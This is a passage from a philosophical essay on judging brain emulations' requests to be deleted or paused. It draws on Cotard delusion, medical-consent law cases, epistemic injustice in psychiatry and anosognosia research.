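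People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The psychologist Andrew Young and his colleagues, including Kate Leafhead, argued that Capgras and Cotard patients start from a similar experience. Because of damage to the emotional side of visual recognition, they recognise a familiar face but feel nothing when they see it. They differ in attributional style, a person's habit of looking for the causes of events in themselves or elsewhere. A man who tends to look outward sees his wife, feels nothing and decides that she is an impostor. A man who tends to look inward decides that something is wrong with him, and in the extreme case that he is dead.

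Gerrans disagrees. He thinks the experiences themselves differ, because Capgras patients lose only their emotional response to faces, while Cotard patients lose their emotional response to everything. He therefore sees no need to bring in attributional style.

The most suggestive evidence for Young's account comes from one patient, KH. *Sequential Cotard and Capgras delusions* (Wright, Young and Hellawell, 1993) reports that KH had the Cotard delusion while depressed and the Capgras delusion while suffering from delusions of persecution. Young's account predicts this pattern if depressed people tend to blame themselves and people with delusions of persecution tend to blame others. But KH's underlying experience may have changed along with his mood, as Gerrans's account would require.

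McKay and Cipolotti (2007), in *Attributional style in a case of Cotard delusion*, carried out the first direct test of Young's account. They gave LU, a 24-year-old woman with the delusion, and ten healthy people a questionnaire that describes good and bad events and asks whether each is due to oneself, other people or circumstances. LU attributed significantly more events to herself than the healthy group did, both overall and for bad events alone. This fits Young's account but comes from only one patient. Because the comparison group was healthy, the test also cannot distinguish an attributional style that produces the delusion from one that comes with being ill or depressed.

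Two later cases don't settle the matter. Bott and colleagues found that Mr C, a 58-year-old US Navy veteran with schizophrenia who believed that he was dead, had an internal attributional style, but he was also moderately depressed. In *Cotard’s*, Edelstyn, Di Rosa and colleagues (2025) compared D.R., a physician who had recovered from the delusion, with four women with depression and four without. D.R. was not depressed at the time, so her result could have been more informative than Mr C's, but the team report it inconsistently. In the results section they write that she attributed bad events to internal causes, whereas in the abstract they describe her style as external.

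If Young is right, an emulation might have the same strange experience as a Cotard patient and never ask to stop. It might instead accuse the operators of being impostors or of replacing its family with copies. Operators who looked only for the statement "I am dead" would miss this experience.

### "As if I were dead"

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts or feelings. They may say they feel as if they were dead, but they know they are alive. Billon argues in *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome* that Cotard patients, who are deluded, have quite similar experiences. In Billon's account, both groups have lost the sense that their experiences are their own.

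This gives the second view some support. Depersonalised people can compare their experience with normal life, and their judgement is intact, so there is less reason to dismiss what they say. Their descriptions can also closely resemble the delusions. The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a standard questionnaire, includes a question about losing sensations such as hunger, so that eating feels like a mechanical routine. Miss X thought she had no need to eat and called food a useless torment. She may have been describing a similar experience without the "as if".

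This comparison is partly circular, because what people say is most of the evidence that their experiences are similar. But if the experiences are similar, they cannot be enough to cause the delusion, which counts against the one-factor account. Gerrans's later work, as Edelstyn and colleagues describe it, offers a reply. He holds that the brain builds a sense of the bodily self in layers, by combining signals from inside the body with emotional responses to them. In depersonalisation the layers are poorly joined, while in Cotard delusion the whole structure collapses. On this account the two groups have different experiences, and the delusion may need no second factor.

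Patients who recover can help decide between these accounts, because one can ask whether the experience went away with the belief. Edelstyn and colleagues mention a 19-year-old man, Mr A, who developed the delusion during autoimmune brain inflammation. He believed his tendons had dried up and his heart was growing, and he could no longer feel the blood in his veins. After six sessions of electroconvulsive therapy the delusion was gone, but he still had odd bodily sensations and now thought one of his kidneys was not working properly, perhaps because of an infection.

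Mr A's sensations seem to have persisted after his judgement recovered, as two-factor theorists would expect. A one-factor theorist could point out that his depersonalisation had also gone, so the experience behind the delusion may have stopped when the delusion did. D.R.'s case is similarly mixed. Four years after her delusion, she still felt that her arms were long, her hips large and her body unusually heavy, but she rarely felt detached from herself.

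If Billon is right, an emulation that said "I feel as if I were dead" could be having much the same experience as one that said "I am dead", and they would differ in how well they judged it. The "as if" could mislead operators, who would probably worry less about the first emulation because it would seem more rational.

### What doctors found in the body and brain

The second view predicts that when someone makes a strange claim about their body, an examination will often find something that corresponds to it. D.R. believed that her insides had dissolved and that food dropped from her mouth into her hollow legs. Before the delusion began, she had felt numbness spread from her upper torso to her arms, head and legs. Edelstyn and colleagues point out that the numb torso corresponds quite well to the missing insides.

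During the same period, D.R.'s face and fingertips tingled and her mouth felt far too large, but these sensations did not become part of the delusion. She also gave this account years later, when she already knew what she had come to believe, and that may have affected which sensations she remembered best. Her medical training probably made her a better observer than most, but it would not have prevented this effect on her memory.

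In Lima, Huarcaya-Victoria and colleagues treated a 50-year-old man with schizophrenia who said that he was dead, that his stomach did not work, that his brain was paralysed and that his face had no blood in it. An endoscopy showed an inflamed oesophagus, and the doctors diagnosed acid reflux, which they think was the origin of his belief about his stomach. They found nothing to explain his claims about his brain and blood. A doctor who ignored everything he said would have missed a treatable illness, but the case gives no reason to expect a physical cause behind every claim.

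*Brain dead yet mind alive* (Charland-Verville, Bruno and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to find a cause of the delusion in the brain. It used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure how much energy different parts of one patient's brain were using. According to BBVA OpenMind, he was 48 and had tried to electrocute himself during a depression. Eight months later he said that his brain had died. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Brains of People With Walking Corpse Syndrome* calls him Graham and reports that he thought he had fried his brain in the bath. He accepted that his mind must be alive, because he could see, think and remember. He couldn't explain how that was possible with a dead brain, but he was still certain that his brain had died.

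The scan found very low activity across large parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. World of Lucid Dreaming's *The Man Who Thinks He's Dead* reports that the researchers compared it to the activity of someone asleep or under anaesthesia. Graham was wrong that his brain was dead, but right that it was in a very unusual state for a man who could walk and talk.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. People cannot feel how much energy their frontal lobes are using, so if the low activity contributed to the delusion, it must have changed something that Graham could feel, and a scan cannot show what that was. The idea of a fried brain had a more obvious source, since he had put an electrical appliance in his bath. His depression or medication might also explain some of the low activity. *Brain dead yet mind alive* describes only one patient.

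Other scans do not show a consistent pattern. *Longitudinal Changes of Regional Cerebral Blood Flow* (Nomura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) compares scans of six patients, taken during the delusion and again afterwards. The scans measured blood flow, which usually rises and falls with brain activity.

| Patient | Blood flow during the delusion | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 56 | Low in frontal and deeper regions | Improved |
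| Woman, 57 | Low in the frontal lobes | Improved |
| Man, 27 | Low in frontal, temporal and parietal regions | Improved except in the temporal lobe |
| Man, 43 | Normal | (nothing to recover) |
| Woman, 62 | Low towards the back of the brain | Unchanged |
| Man, 52 | High in the prefrontal cortex, low towards the back | Partly improved |

The first three patients resemble Graham, at least in their frontal lobes. The 52-year-old had the opposite change there, and the 43-year-old had no abnormality at all. Nomura and colleagues suggest that the patients' ages, illnesses and treatments may explain the differences. If an emulation said it was dead but had normal frontal lobe activity, operators would have little reason to conclude that its experience was normal.

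Researchers are unlikely to get much larger samples soon. *A Neuropsychiatric Analysis of the Cotard Delusion*, one of the bigger studies of individual patients, includes only 12 adults, found by searching hospital records. Nearly all the other published evidence consists of single cases. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case when a patient's words memorably match a physical finding, so the published matches probably make the second view look better than it is.

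### The aciclovir cases

A few patients have developed the delusion after taking aciclovir, a drug for herpes infections, or valaciclovir, which the body turns into aciclovir. The body breaks some of the aciclovir down into CMMG, which healthy kidneys remove. CMMG can build up in people whose kidneys have failed.

The Independent's *Reversing walking corpse syndrome* describes a woman who ran into a hospital, extremely anxious. Doctors gave her dialysis. Afterwards she explained that she had been anxious because she had an overwhelming feeling that she was dead. Within a few hours she was "pretty sure" that she wasn't dead, although she still insisted that her left arm was not hers. After 24 hours all her symptoms had gone.

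*Cotard Syndrome Resulting From Valacyclovir Toxicity* (Kassam and Cunningham, 2018) reports a similar case in which the patient's mood was very different. Ms A, a 55-year-old woman with kidney cancer who was on dialysis at home, had been taking 3,000 mg of valaciclovir a day for shingles, when someone with her kidney function should have had 500 mg. She arrived at the hospital laughing, dancing and screaming, "I am in Heaven." She did not know where she was or what the date was, and her EEG was abnormal throughout. The doctors gave her four hours of dialysis on each of three days. By the second day she no longer believed she was dead, and by the third she was back to normal.

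These cases are the clearest evidence that a fault alone can make a person say "I am dead". The delusion appeared when CMMG built up and disappeared when dialysis removed it. Dialysis also removes other waste products, so CMMG may not be the only cause, and most people who react badly to aciclovir become confused or drowsy without thinking that they are dead. Even so, neither woman's delusion seems to have been a considered response to her life or her illness.

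The statement may be more than a symptom, because the woman in The Independent's account described the feeling of being dead after treatment had begun to work, when she was coming to doubt that she was dead. She had little reason to invent the feeling by then. Recovered patients' accounts of an episode are therefore better evidence of what it was like than their statements during it, though a poisoned brain may not have stored reliable memories. Operators might be able to repair an emulation's fault and then ask it about the episode, which would be a reason to pause and repair it rather than delete it.

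Her description also suggests a simpler route to the delusion than the ones above. Gerrans and the two-factor theorists assume that a patient feels something odd and then thinks of death as an explanation. This woman reported a feeling that she was dead. If death was already part of the experience, she only had to believe what she felt, without inferring anything.

Ms A said much the same thing as this woman but seemed delighted, and she told the doctors she had no complaints. So even if "I am dead" reports a real experience, the experience isn't necessarily bad.

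### Empty speech or belief?

In 1991 Berrios, who later co-wrote the review of 100 cases, argued that delusions are empty speech acts, which have the form of beliefs but contain no information about the world or the speaker. If he is right, a doctor can learn from "I am dead" that the patient is ill, but the words do not describe an experience. For an emulation, the practical result would be close to that of the symptom view.

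Philosophers who hold that delusions are beliefs reply that patients draw conclusions from them, defend them and act on them, as people normally do with beliefs. When doctors asked Mr C whether he was suicidal, Bott and colleagues report, he answered, "I am dead, how can I be suicidal?" He also reasoned that a dead man should have no energy, and said that demons supplied his. Another man believed that he had drowned, and concluded that he could be violent without fear of prosecution. Miss X thought that only fire could kill her, and tried to burn herself. It is hard to see how words with no content could have led these patients to such different conclusions, each of which fit what the patient believed.

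The opponents can point to behaviour that one might not expect from people who really believed they were dead. The man in Lima said that he was already dead but refused to eat because he was afraid of dying. Mr C, who thought suicide made no sense for him, had come to the hospital after calling a crisis line about suicidal thoughts. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has argued that this sets too high a standard for belief. Healthy people also hold beliefs that contradict each other, resist evidence and fail to guide what they do, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

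The reply seems stronger than the objection for the Cotard patients described here. Their behaviour was inconsistent but not random. Berrios's claim that delusions contain no information about the speaker also fits badly with D.R.'s numb torso and the Lima patient's reflux, although two matches among so many unexplained claims are weak evidence.

But a delusion can be a belief without being a report of an experience, and Mr C's may be an example. He held that life belongs only to God, and he inferred that he, as a human being, must be dead. During his first two weeks in hospital, staff repeatedly asked him about his religious ideas, and he moved from saying that he was physically dead to speaking of a spiritual death. After a month they asked whether eating, drinking and showering were evidence that he was alive, and he replied that he was "probably alive". He was also taking new medication,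 so the conversations may not explain the change. If they do, they worked by changing his mind about an argument. An emulation could reach "I am dead" in the same way, for instance by reasoning that nobody could have survived the scan that destroyed the original brain, and its statement might then not report any strange experience.

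## The view that a false belief does not by itself cancel a request

In England and the United States, a patient's delusions alone don't entitle doctors to perform an operation the patient refuses, even if it could save the patient's life. The third view applies this approach to emulations. An emulation that says "I am dead, switch me off" may be wrong about being dead, but its operators still have to take the request seriously.

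This view has two versions. In the first, which comes from the law on medical consent, the test is whether the emulation can make this particular decision. In the second, from the philosophy of psychiatry, listeners should believe what a speaker says about its own mind until they have a specific reason not to.

### Understanding and appreciation

Lawyers and doctors call the ability to make a particular decision decisional capacity. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed an influential way to assess it, using four abilities. An emulation that asks for deletion would have all four if it could do the following:

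1. Understand the relevant facts, such as that nobody can restore it if it has no backup.
2. Appreciate that these facts apply to itself.
3. Reason about its options, for example by comparing deletion with a pause or a repair in light of what it cares about.
4. Express a choice, and keep to it long enough for the operators to know what it wants.

Delusions often interfere with appreciation while leaving understanding intact. A patient may be able to explain that untreated gangrene kills, and that his doctors say he has it, while insisting that his own foot is fine. An emulation with a Cotard-like delusion could likewise accurately explain what deletion does to emulations, yet believe it has nothing to lose because it is already dead.

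England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains a similar list, which Viggers summarises in *The functional test for capacity*. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Courts must start by presuming that a person has capacity, and cannot infer incapacity just because a decision is unwise. Appreciation is not on the list, so English judges have had to work out how far someone can disbelieve the facts and still be able to use or weigh them.

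### Two patients with gangrene

Mary Northern was 72 and lived alone in Nashville when she developed gangrene in both feet from frostbite and probably burns. Her surgeons wanted to amputate. *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (Todd, 1978), a Tennessee Court of Appeals judgment, records that she refused because she was sure her feet were healing. A psychiatrist found her generally lucid but reported that she tended to think her feet were black from soot or dirt. When two of the judges visited her in intensive care, she looked at her feet and would not accept that the flesh was dead.

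The court found that she lacked the capacity to decide about her feet, even though she was intelligent and seemed to be of sound mind on other subjects. Todd wrote that capacity includes the ability to "perceive, appreciate all relevant facts", and that a person can have it for some matters and not others. Todd compared this to a blind person, who can work out the shape of a small object by handling it but cannot observe the shape of a cloud.

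Northern wanted to live and to keep her feet, and she would not discuss the possibility that she couldn't do both. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose them, she said "possibly". The court said more than once that it would have respected her refusal if she had acknowledged her condition and chosen death. Instead it authorised a state official to consent for her, but only if both surgeons certified that she needed the amputation immediately to survive. They never operated, because complications had made surgery more dangerous. She died that May, when a clot from the gangrenous tissue reached a vital organ.

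The English case concerned C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost 30 years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. According to Wheeler (2023), in *Capacity*, C believed that he had had an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in one foot. His surgeon gave him at most a 15% chance of survival without a below-knee amputation. *The Right to Choose* (1994) reports that C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which worked. When the hospital would not promise never to amputate, he asked the High Court for an injunction.

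C's own psychiatrist was certain that he could not make the decision. An outside expert thought that C's illness had reduced his capacity but not removed it, and found no sign that his delusions of persecution had led him to blame the authorities for his foot. The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, preferred the outside expert's view, partly because nobody had told C's psychiatrist that the smaller operation had lowered the risk of death. Under the test Thorpe used, reported in The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), C had to be able to take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. C met this test, and Thorpe granted the injunction.

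| | Mary Northern | C |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that worried the doctors | Her feet were only dirty and would heal | He was a great doctor, and people were persecuting him |
| Estimated survival without amputation | 5 to 10% | At most 15%, before the smaller operation |
| Estimated survival with amputation | About 50% | About 85% |
| Would they rather die than lose a foot? | "Possibly" | Yes |
| Did the court find capacity? | No | Yes |

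The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table, because C didn't fully accept what his doctors told him either. Wheeler reports that C was confident of surviving with the help of God and of "the good doctors and the good nurses". C knew he would die one day but did not think his foot would be the cause, although at some stage he accepted that keeping it might kill him. Even the outside expert thought C did not really believe the information, and could not tell whether this was due to his illness or to ordinary conviction. Thorpe's conclusion that C believed it "in his own way" seems generous.

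What C had and Northern lacked was a clear answer to the question of what he would want if the doctors were right. He would rather die. His refusal therefore did not depend on his optimism about the foot, let alone on his imaginary medical career. Northern never gave such an answer, so as far as anyone could tell, she was refusing surgery only because she thought her feet would heal. The two cases suggest a rule: a false belief counts against a decision when the decision rests on it, meaning that the person would decide differently without it. (C's optimism turned out to be justified. He probably lived for at least ten more years and died of heart disease.)

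In a separate opinion in Northern's case, Judge Drowota discussed a Pennsylvania case that fits the same rule. A woman named Yetter gave delusional reasons for refusing surgery, but the court respected her refusal. She had refused the same treatment earlier, while competent, and the court found that the delusions were not her main reason.

### Does the patient have to believe the doctors?

A later English case complicates the rule. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had an incurable disease that was destroying her muscles and organs. Her doctors told her she was close to death, but she did not believe them. She wanted to travel to North America for an experimental treatment and to "die trying to live" (King, 2024, *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh*). Two psychiatrists who assessed her thought she had capacity. The trial judge disagreed, reasoning that nobody can weigh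 information they do not believe.

The Court of Appeal overturned this decision in July 2024, ten months after she died. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes the court's reasoning. Disbelief may show that a person cannot understand or weigh the facts, but it doesn't always. Someone can understand what the doctors say and what it would mean if true, and still think the doctors are mistaken.

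Yet her decision apparently rested on a belief that her doctors considered false. If the rule depended only on that, she should have failed. The difference seems to be where the belief came from. One of the psychiatrists would not call it a delusion, because her family, whom she loved and trusted, believed the same thing. Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) goes further and argues that her beliefs came from her desire to survive and so expressed her autonomy. The rule therefore needs a second condition. A false belief undermines a decision if the decision rests on it and the belief comes from an impairment that prevents the person from using the facts.

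An emulation with a known fault could meet the second condition fairly easily, but its operators would have to show that the fault caused the belief. The emulation's disagreement with them about its own state would not be enough.

### Three requests from emulations

Suppose the operators have explained to an emulation what they know about its condition, and it still asks them to delete it. They can apply the rule by asking it why, and then what it would want if their account were right.

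The emulation with a Cotard-like delusion might answer that nobody should keep a dead person running. Its request would then rest entirely on the delusion, and it would have misjudged the stakes because it thinks it has nothing left to lose. This is close to Northern's situation, and a court that followed her case would probably find that the emulation lacked capacity. If the emulation instead said that it felt unbearable dread and would want to stop even if it turned out to be alive, its request would be more like C's refusal.

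It is not quite as good as C's, though, because C accepted at some point that he really might die. An emulation that is certain it is dead may treat a question about being alive as a game, as a living person might treat a question about what they would do as a ghost. Evidence from before the delusion would be more useful. Miss X's wish to die, for instance, apparently began before her belief that she had no organs. But she was already severely ill by then, so the wish has less authority than Yetter's earlier refusal.

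An emulation modelled on anosognosia would be unaware of its own fault, as some stroke patients are unaware of their paralysis. Suppose its operators offer to repair it, and it replies that nothing is wrong and that it wants them to switch it off rather than tamper with its mind. If it objects to the repair only because it sees nothing to repair, its request has the same weakness as Northern's refusal. If it would rather stop than let anyone alter its mind, even supposing that the fault is real, its answer is like C's.

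Being unaware of a fault is not enough to show incapacity. In a 2025 English case about a man known as CT, Mrs Justice Theis held that assessors cannot use a lack of insight as a shortcut to a finding of incapacity (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*). Assessors must record what they mean by lack of insight and how it affects the decision (Mental Health Law Online, *CT v London Borough of Lambeth*). If an emulation did not know that its simulated left arm was paralysed, but wanted to stop because everyone it loved had died, its ignorance about the arm would have no bearing on the request.

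Confabulation is the hardest of the three syndromes for the rule to handle. Imagine an emulation that says, "We agreed before the scan that you would run me for a week, and the week is over." The records show no such agreement. The operators tell it this and ask whether it still wants to stop. It says yes, because its sister is waiting for it, but it has no sister. If it keeps producing new reasons as the operators refute the old ones, the request does not seem to rest on any one of them. The emulation may have a lasting wish that it cannot explain, like the split-brain patient who picked the shovel for a good reason he could not report. Or it may be inventing each answer, in which case its "yes" is no more reliable than its claim to have a sister. Asking the emulation what it would want without the false belief only helps if its answers are more reliable than its memories.

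Operators could avoid some of this difficulty if the original person had left instructions before the scan. These would resemble advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would refuse if they later lost capacity. Thorpe's injunction protected C against future amputations as well as the one his surgeon had planned, and *The Right to Choose* notes that some commentators took this as support for such directives. However, an emulation might not accept that it was the person who had signed the instructions.

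### Pausing, deleting and refusing treatment

The capacity a decision requires may depend on what is at stake. Thorpe relied on an earlier judgment in which Lord Donaldson held that doctors must ask whether a patient's capacity has fallen below the level needed for a refusal as important as the one being made. A damaged emulation could therefore have enough capacity to ask for a pause but too little to ask for deletion. Operators unsure about its capacity could grant the pause, provided they kept its data safe and had some plan for what to do next.

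The comparison with medical consent is incomplete because Northern and C were both refusing something, and the law gives capable adults a much stronger right to refuse an intervention than to demand one. It isn't clear whether a stop request is a refusal or a demand. If running an emulation is like keeping a patient on dialysis, the emulation is refusing further treatment. If running is simply what it means for an emulation to be alive, deletion looks more like killing someone at their request. Capacity would matter in either case, but in the second it might not be enough to justify deletion.

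Even if the emulation were found to lack capacity, its wishes would still be relevant. In Northern's case, Drowota still tried to work out what she would have chosen if she had understood the facts. English courts decide for patients who lack capacity according to their best interests, and the patient's own wishes can weigh heavily. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a 73-year-old with schizophrenia who heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. He had refused to have his foot amputated, though he would soon die of an infected leg without the operation. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that Mr B lacked capacity but would not authorise the amputation.

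Jackson wrote that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights and that it would be wrong to apply "any automatic discount" to Mr B's point of view (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Capacity is not an off switch*). One of his reasons might not apply to a new emulation. According to University Hospital Southampton, Mr B's religious beliefs were so long-standing that the judge regarded them as part of who he was. A delusion that appeared when operators first started an emulation would be harder to regard as part of who the emulation is.

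### Unusual values

The main objection to judging requests by appreciation is that assessors may mistake unusual values for a failure to appreciate the facts. An assessor who cannot imagine why anyone who had grasped the situation would choose to die may treat the choice itself as proof that the person hasn't grasped it.

BioEdge, a bioethics news site, describes an English case from 2015 in which this was a danger. A woman who had lost her relationship and her home and was deep in debt took 60 paracetamol tablets. She survived, but her kidneys failed. Her doctors were cautiously optimistic, though she would need months of dialysis. She refused it, knowing that she would die. Two psychiatrists doubted that she was able to make the decision. The judgment, *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (MacDonald, 2015), begins by affirming that a person with capacity may refuse life-saving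 treatment, and the court found that she had capacity.

Defenders of the appreciation test can reply that it concerns facts, not values. Drowota made this point about Northern, writing that the court thought her incompetent because she could not grasp basic facts about her feet, not because she refused what a "normal" person would choose. The judges could see and smell those feet, so there was little risk that they were merely imposing their own preferences.

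An emulation's claims about itself may be much harder to check. Suppose it says, "The person you scanned is dead and I'm only a recording, so nothing is lost if you delete me." An assessor could take this for a Cotard-like delusion, but a healthy emulation could reason its way to the same conclusion, and some philosophers would agree with much of it. The assessor can't settle the question by examination, as a doctor can by looking at a patient's feet. The appreciation test works best when a request depends on facts that someone else can observe, such as whether the emulation has a backup. A request modelled on Cotard delusion may depend on whether the emulation is alive, which is where the test works worst.

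### Believing the speaker by default

The other version of the view starts from how readily listeners dismiss people with mental illness. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. Fricker's example is a white police officer who stops a black driver, asks whether the car is his, and doesn't believe him when he truthfully says yes.

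Crichton and colleagues think that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to this. One reason is that doctors may infer from one delusion that nothing the patient says is credible. Another is that doctors learn to trust "hard" evidence, such as scans and blood tests, more than what patients tell them. They give three examples:

- A young man in a Munich hospital said that he was related to the leader of the Soviet Union. The consultant took this as a grandiose delusion, but it was true.
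- Police found smoke damage in the home of a former nun, who said she had been burning incense for years to drive away evil spirits. A hospital detained her. A tribunal later decided that her beliefs fitted her religion and that there was no evidence of psychosis.
- A young man who had stood near the edge of a cliff for about an hour agreed to stay in hospital voluntarily. Staff did not trust him to stay and had him detained. His community nurse told the tribunal that he had gone to the same cliff many times and had been a voluntary patient before, and the tribunal ended the detention.

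They recommend that doctors believe what patients say about their own desires and beliefs unless there is good reason not to. They concede that people can be wrong about their own minds, but point out that often nobody else has access to what a person wants. By this standard, operators who hear "switch me off" should start by assuming that the emulation wants to be switched off, even if it is plainly wrong about being dead.

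The point about hard evidence may apply more strongly to emulations than to patients. Operators might be able to record the activity of every simulated neuron, and they could easily come to trust the recordings over the emulation's own account, but they would still have to interpret them. Crichton and colleagues point out that a doctor cannot diagnose epilepsy from unusual brain waves without the altered consciousness or involuntary movements that go with them. Similarly, operators could not use normal-looking activity to refute a report of pain unless they already knew what pain looks like in that emulation.

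The psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim reject the recommendation. They argue that a psychiatric diagnosis can be relevant to whether a patient's statements are reliable, whereas a driver's race has no bearing on whether he knows who owns his car. They also think that three striking cases don't show how psychiatrists usually behave. Ordinary good practice would have prevented the mistakes, since the staff who detained the man from the cliff should have read his notes and called the people who knew him.

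In their own counterexample, a depressed patient in an emergency room denies having recently tried to kill himself. A blood test shows a nearly toxic level of a common painkiller, and marks around his neck suggest a hanging attempt. A doctor who simply took his word would be failing him. Similarly, if an emulation said it was content but had twice tried to shut itself down, its operators shouldn't assume it was content.

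Harris, Spencer and Kidd (2023) defend the importance of the concept of epistemic injustice and stress that it covers a wide range of wrongs, so psychiatrists who rarely disbelieve their patients could still commit others. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, from Psychiatry at the Margins, argues that clinical care cannot be good if doctors are unjust about whom they believe, just as it cannot be good if they are racist. Doctors therefore can't use good care as an excuse to ignore epistemic justice.

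The two sides are closer than this suggests. Crichton, Carel and Kidd allow doctors to disbelieve a patient for a good reason, and the blood test and neck marks are surely good reasons. Kious, Lewis and Kim say that psychiatrists trust their patients most of the time, and that no psychiatrist they know of would treat a patient as unreliable about everything because of a delusion about his ancestry. They disagree mainly about whether doctors need a special warning against prejudice. The case for a warning is probably stronger for operators of human emulations than for doctors in a modern hospital, because there is no record of how operators treat emulations and no established practice to correct their mistakes.

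Being disbelieved can also affect what people are willing to say. Crichton and colleagues note that experienced patients become reluctant to mention psychotic symptoms, because this could lead to detention and forced medication. An emulation would have more to fear. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states. If operators edited the emulation after every strange stop request until the request went away, it might learn not to mention that it wanted to stop.

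### Sandberg's principle

The argument about testimonial injustice assumes that there is someone to believe. An operator might well doubt that an emulation has a mind, though nobody doubts that a psychiatric patient does. For this kind of uncertainty, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle in *Ethics of brain emulations*, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, that people should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Sandberg developed the principle for emulated animals, but told Live Science much the same about emulated people, saying that even if we doubt that they feel anything, "it is better to assume they do."

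An operator who accepts the principle cannot dismiss "I'm in agony" on the grounds that software feels nothing. But the principle only concerns what the emulation might be capable of feeling, and does not make its description of its own state more likely to be correct. The person whose brain was emulated could feel agony, but a brain injury could also have made them say "I'm in agony" when they felt none.

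It is also unclear what to compare a damaged emulation with. If the original person was healthy, the nearest human equivalent may be a patient with similar damage, but sometimes there may be no equivalent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so incoherent that she hardly seems to have beliefs or desires. After a long period of adjustment, her thinking resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she plausibly has emotions. Emma has no single original whose mental properties she could share. If she asked to stop at the earliest stage, her request might not express a wish.

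Sandberg's approach can also count against granting a request. BioEdge quotes his argument that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human in the same condition, it would be wrong to do it to the emulation. He worries that this could leave operators caring for many emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. But human practice offers little guidance on whether pausing an emulation would be wrong, because doctors cannot pause a patient and resume years later.

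### When the operators know about the fault

A presumption in favour of the speaker is most useful when operators only vaguely suspect that something is wrong with the emulation. It gives much less guidance once they have found a specific fault, because they then need to know which statements the fault casts doubt on, and how much.

An emulation might report unbearable pain and ask to stop, and its operators might then discover that the scan missed many of the synapses that normally dampen pain signals. One operator argues that the fault explains the report, so there is no longer any reason to believe it. Another replies that losing those synapses is likely to cause real pain. Both could accept Sandberg's principle and agree that they should believe the emulation unless they have good reason not to. They disagree about whether the fault has produced the pain or only the report of it.

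The operators could ask whether the fault affects this particular statement, as the outside expert did with C's delusions, and in easier cases this would help. If the missing synapses had stored memories of childhood holidays, their loss would give the operators little reason to doubt a report of pain. But the expert could find out what C's delusions were about by talking to him, whereas a list of missing synapses does not show which beliefs and feelings are affected, and the emulation might be unable to say.

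## Anosognosia and whether a speaker knows more than they say

The third view recommends asking an emulation what it wants, but this works only if its answers reflect what it knows. After a stroke, a man who cannot move his left arm or leg may say that both are fine, yet not object to staying in bed all day. On the fourth view, his behaviour may be a better guide to what he knows than his words.

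That is possible only if something in the speaker's brain registers what the speaker denies and affects something other than speech. Some patients with anosognosia show evidence of both, but not all do.

### From Babinski to the first days after a stroke

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for "without knowledge of illness". He described two patients with strokes in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* (2026) notes that he wondered whether only right-sided damage could cause it. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reports that he also considered whether such patients were pretending, and concluded that they were not. He left out people with dementia so that general mental decline could not explain the denial.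 Some families thought the unawareness was a blessing and asked him not to disturb it.

Many researchers grade anosognosia on a four-point scale that the Italian neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published in 1986. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when a doctor asks a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when the doctor asks about the limb. They score 2 if they admit it only after the doctor demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. A score of 2 or 3 usually counts as anosognosia.

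Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) used this scale in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* to follow patients from the first days after a stroke. They recruited 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes and weak or paralysed left arms, though not everyone could take part in every assessment.

| Time since the stroke | Patients tested | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Share with anosognosia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
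| About 3 days | 50 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 25 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 18% |
| 6 months or more | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |

The last row probably slightly overstates recovery from anosognosia. Five of those 19 people had regained most of the strength in their arm, so they had little weakness left to be unaware of.

Unawareness may be most common when the stroke begins. Three days later, the team asked patients how it had begun. Only 35% could describe their symptoms adequately, and only 26% recalled an emotional reaction. Others said things like "I felt calm and everything was OK", and many had not thought of asking for help. The patients had fresh brain damage when they were asked, so some may have noticed more during the stroke than they could later recall.

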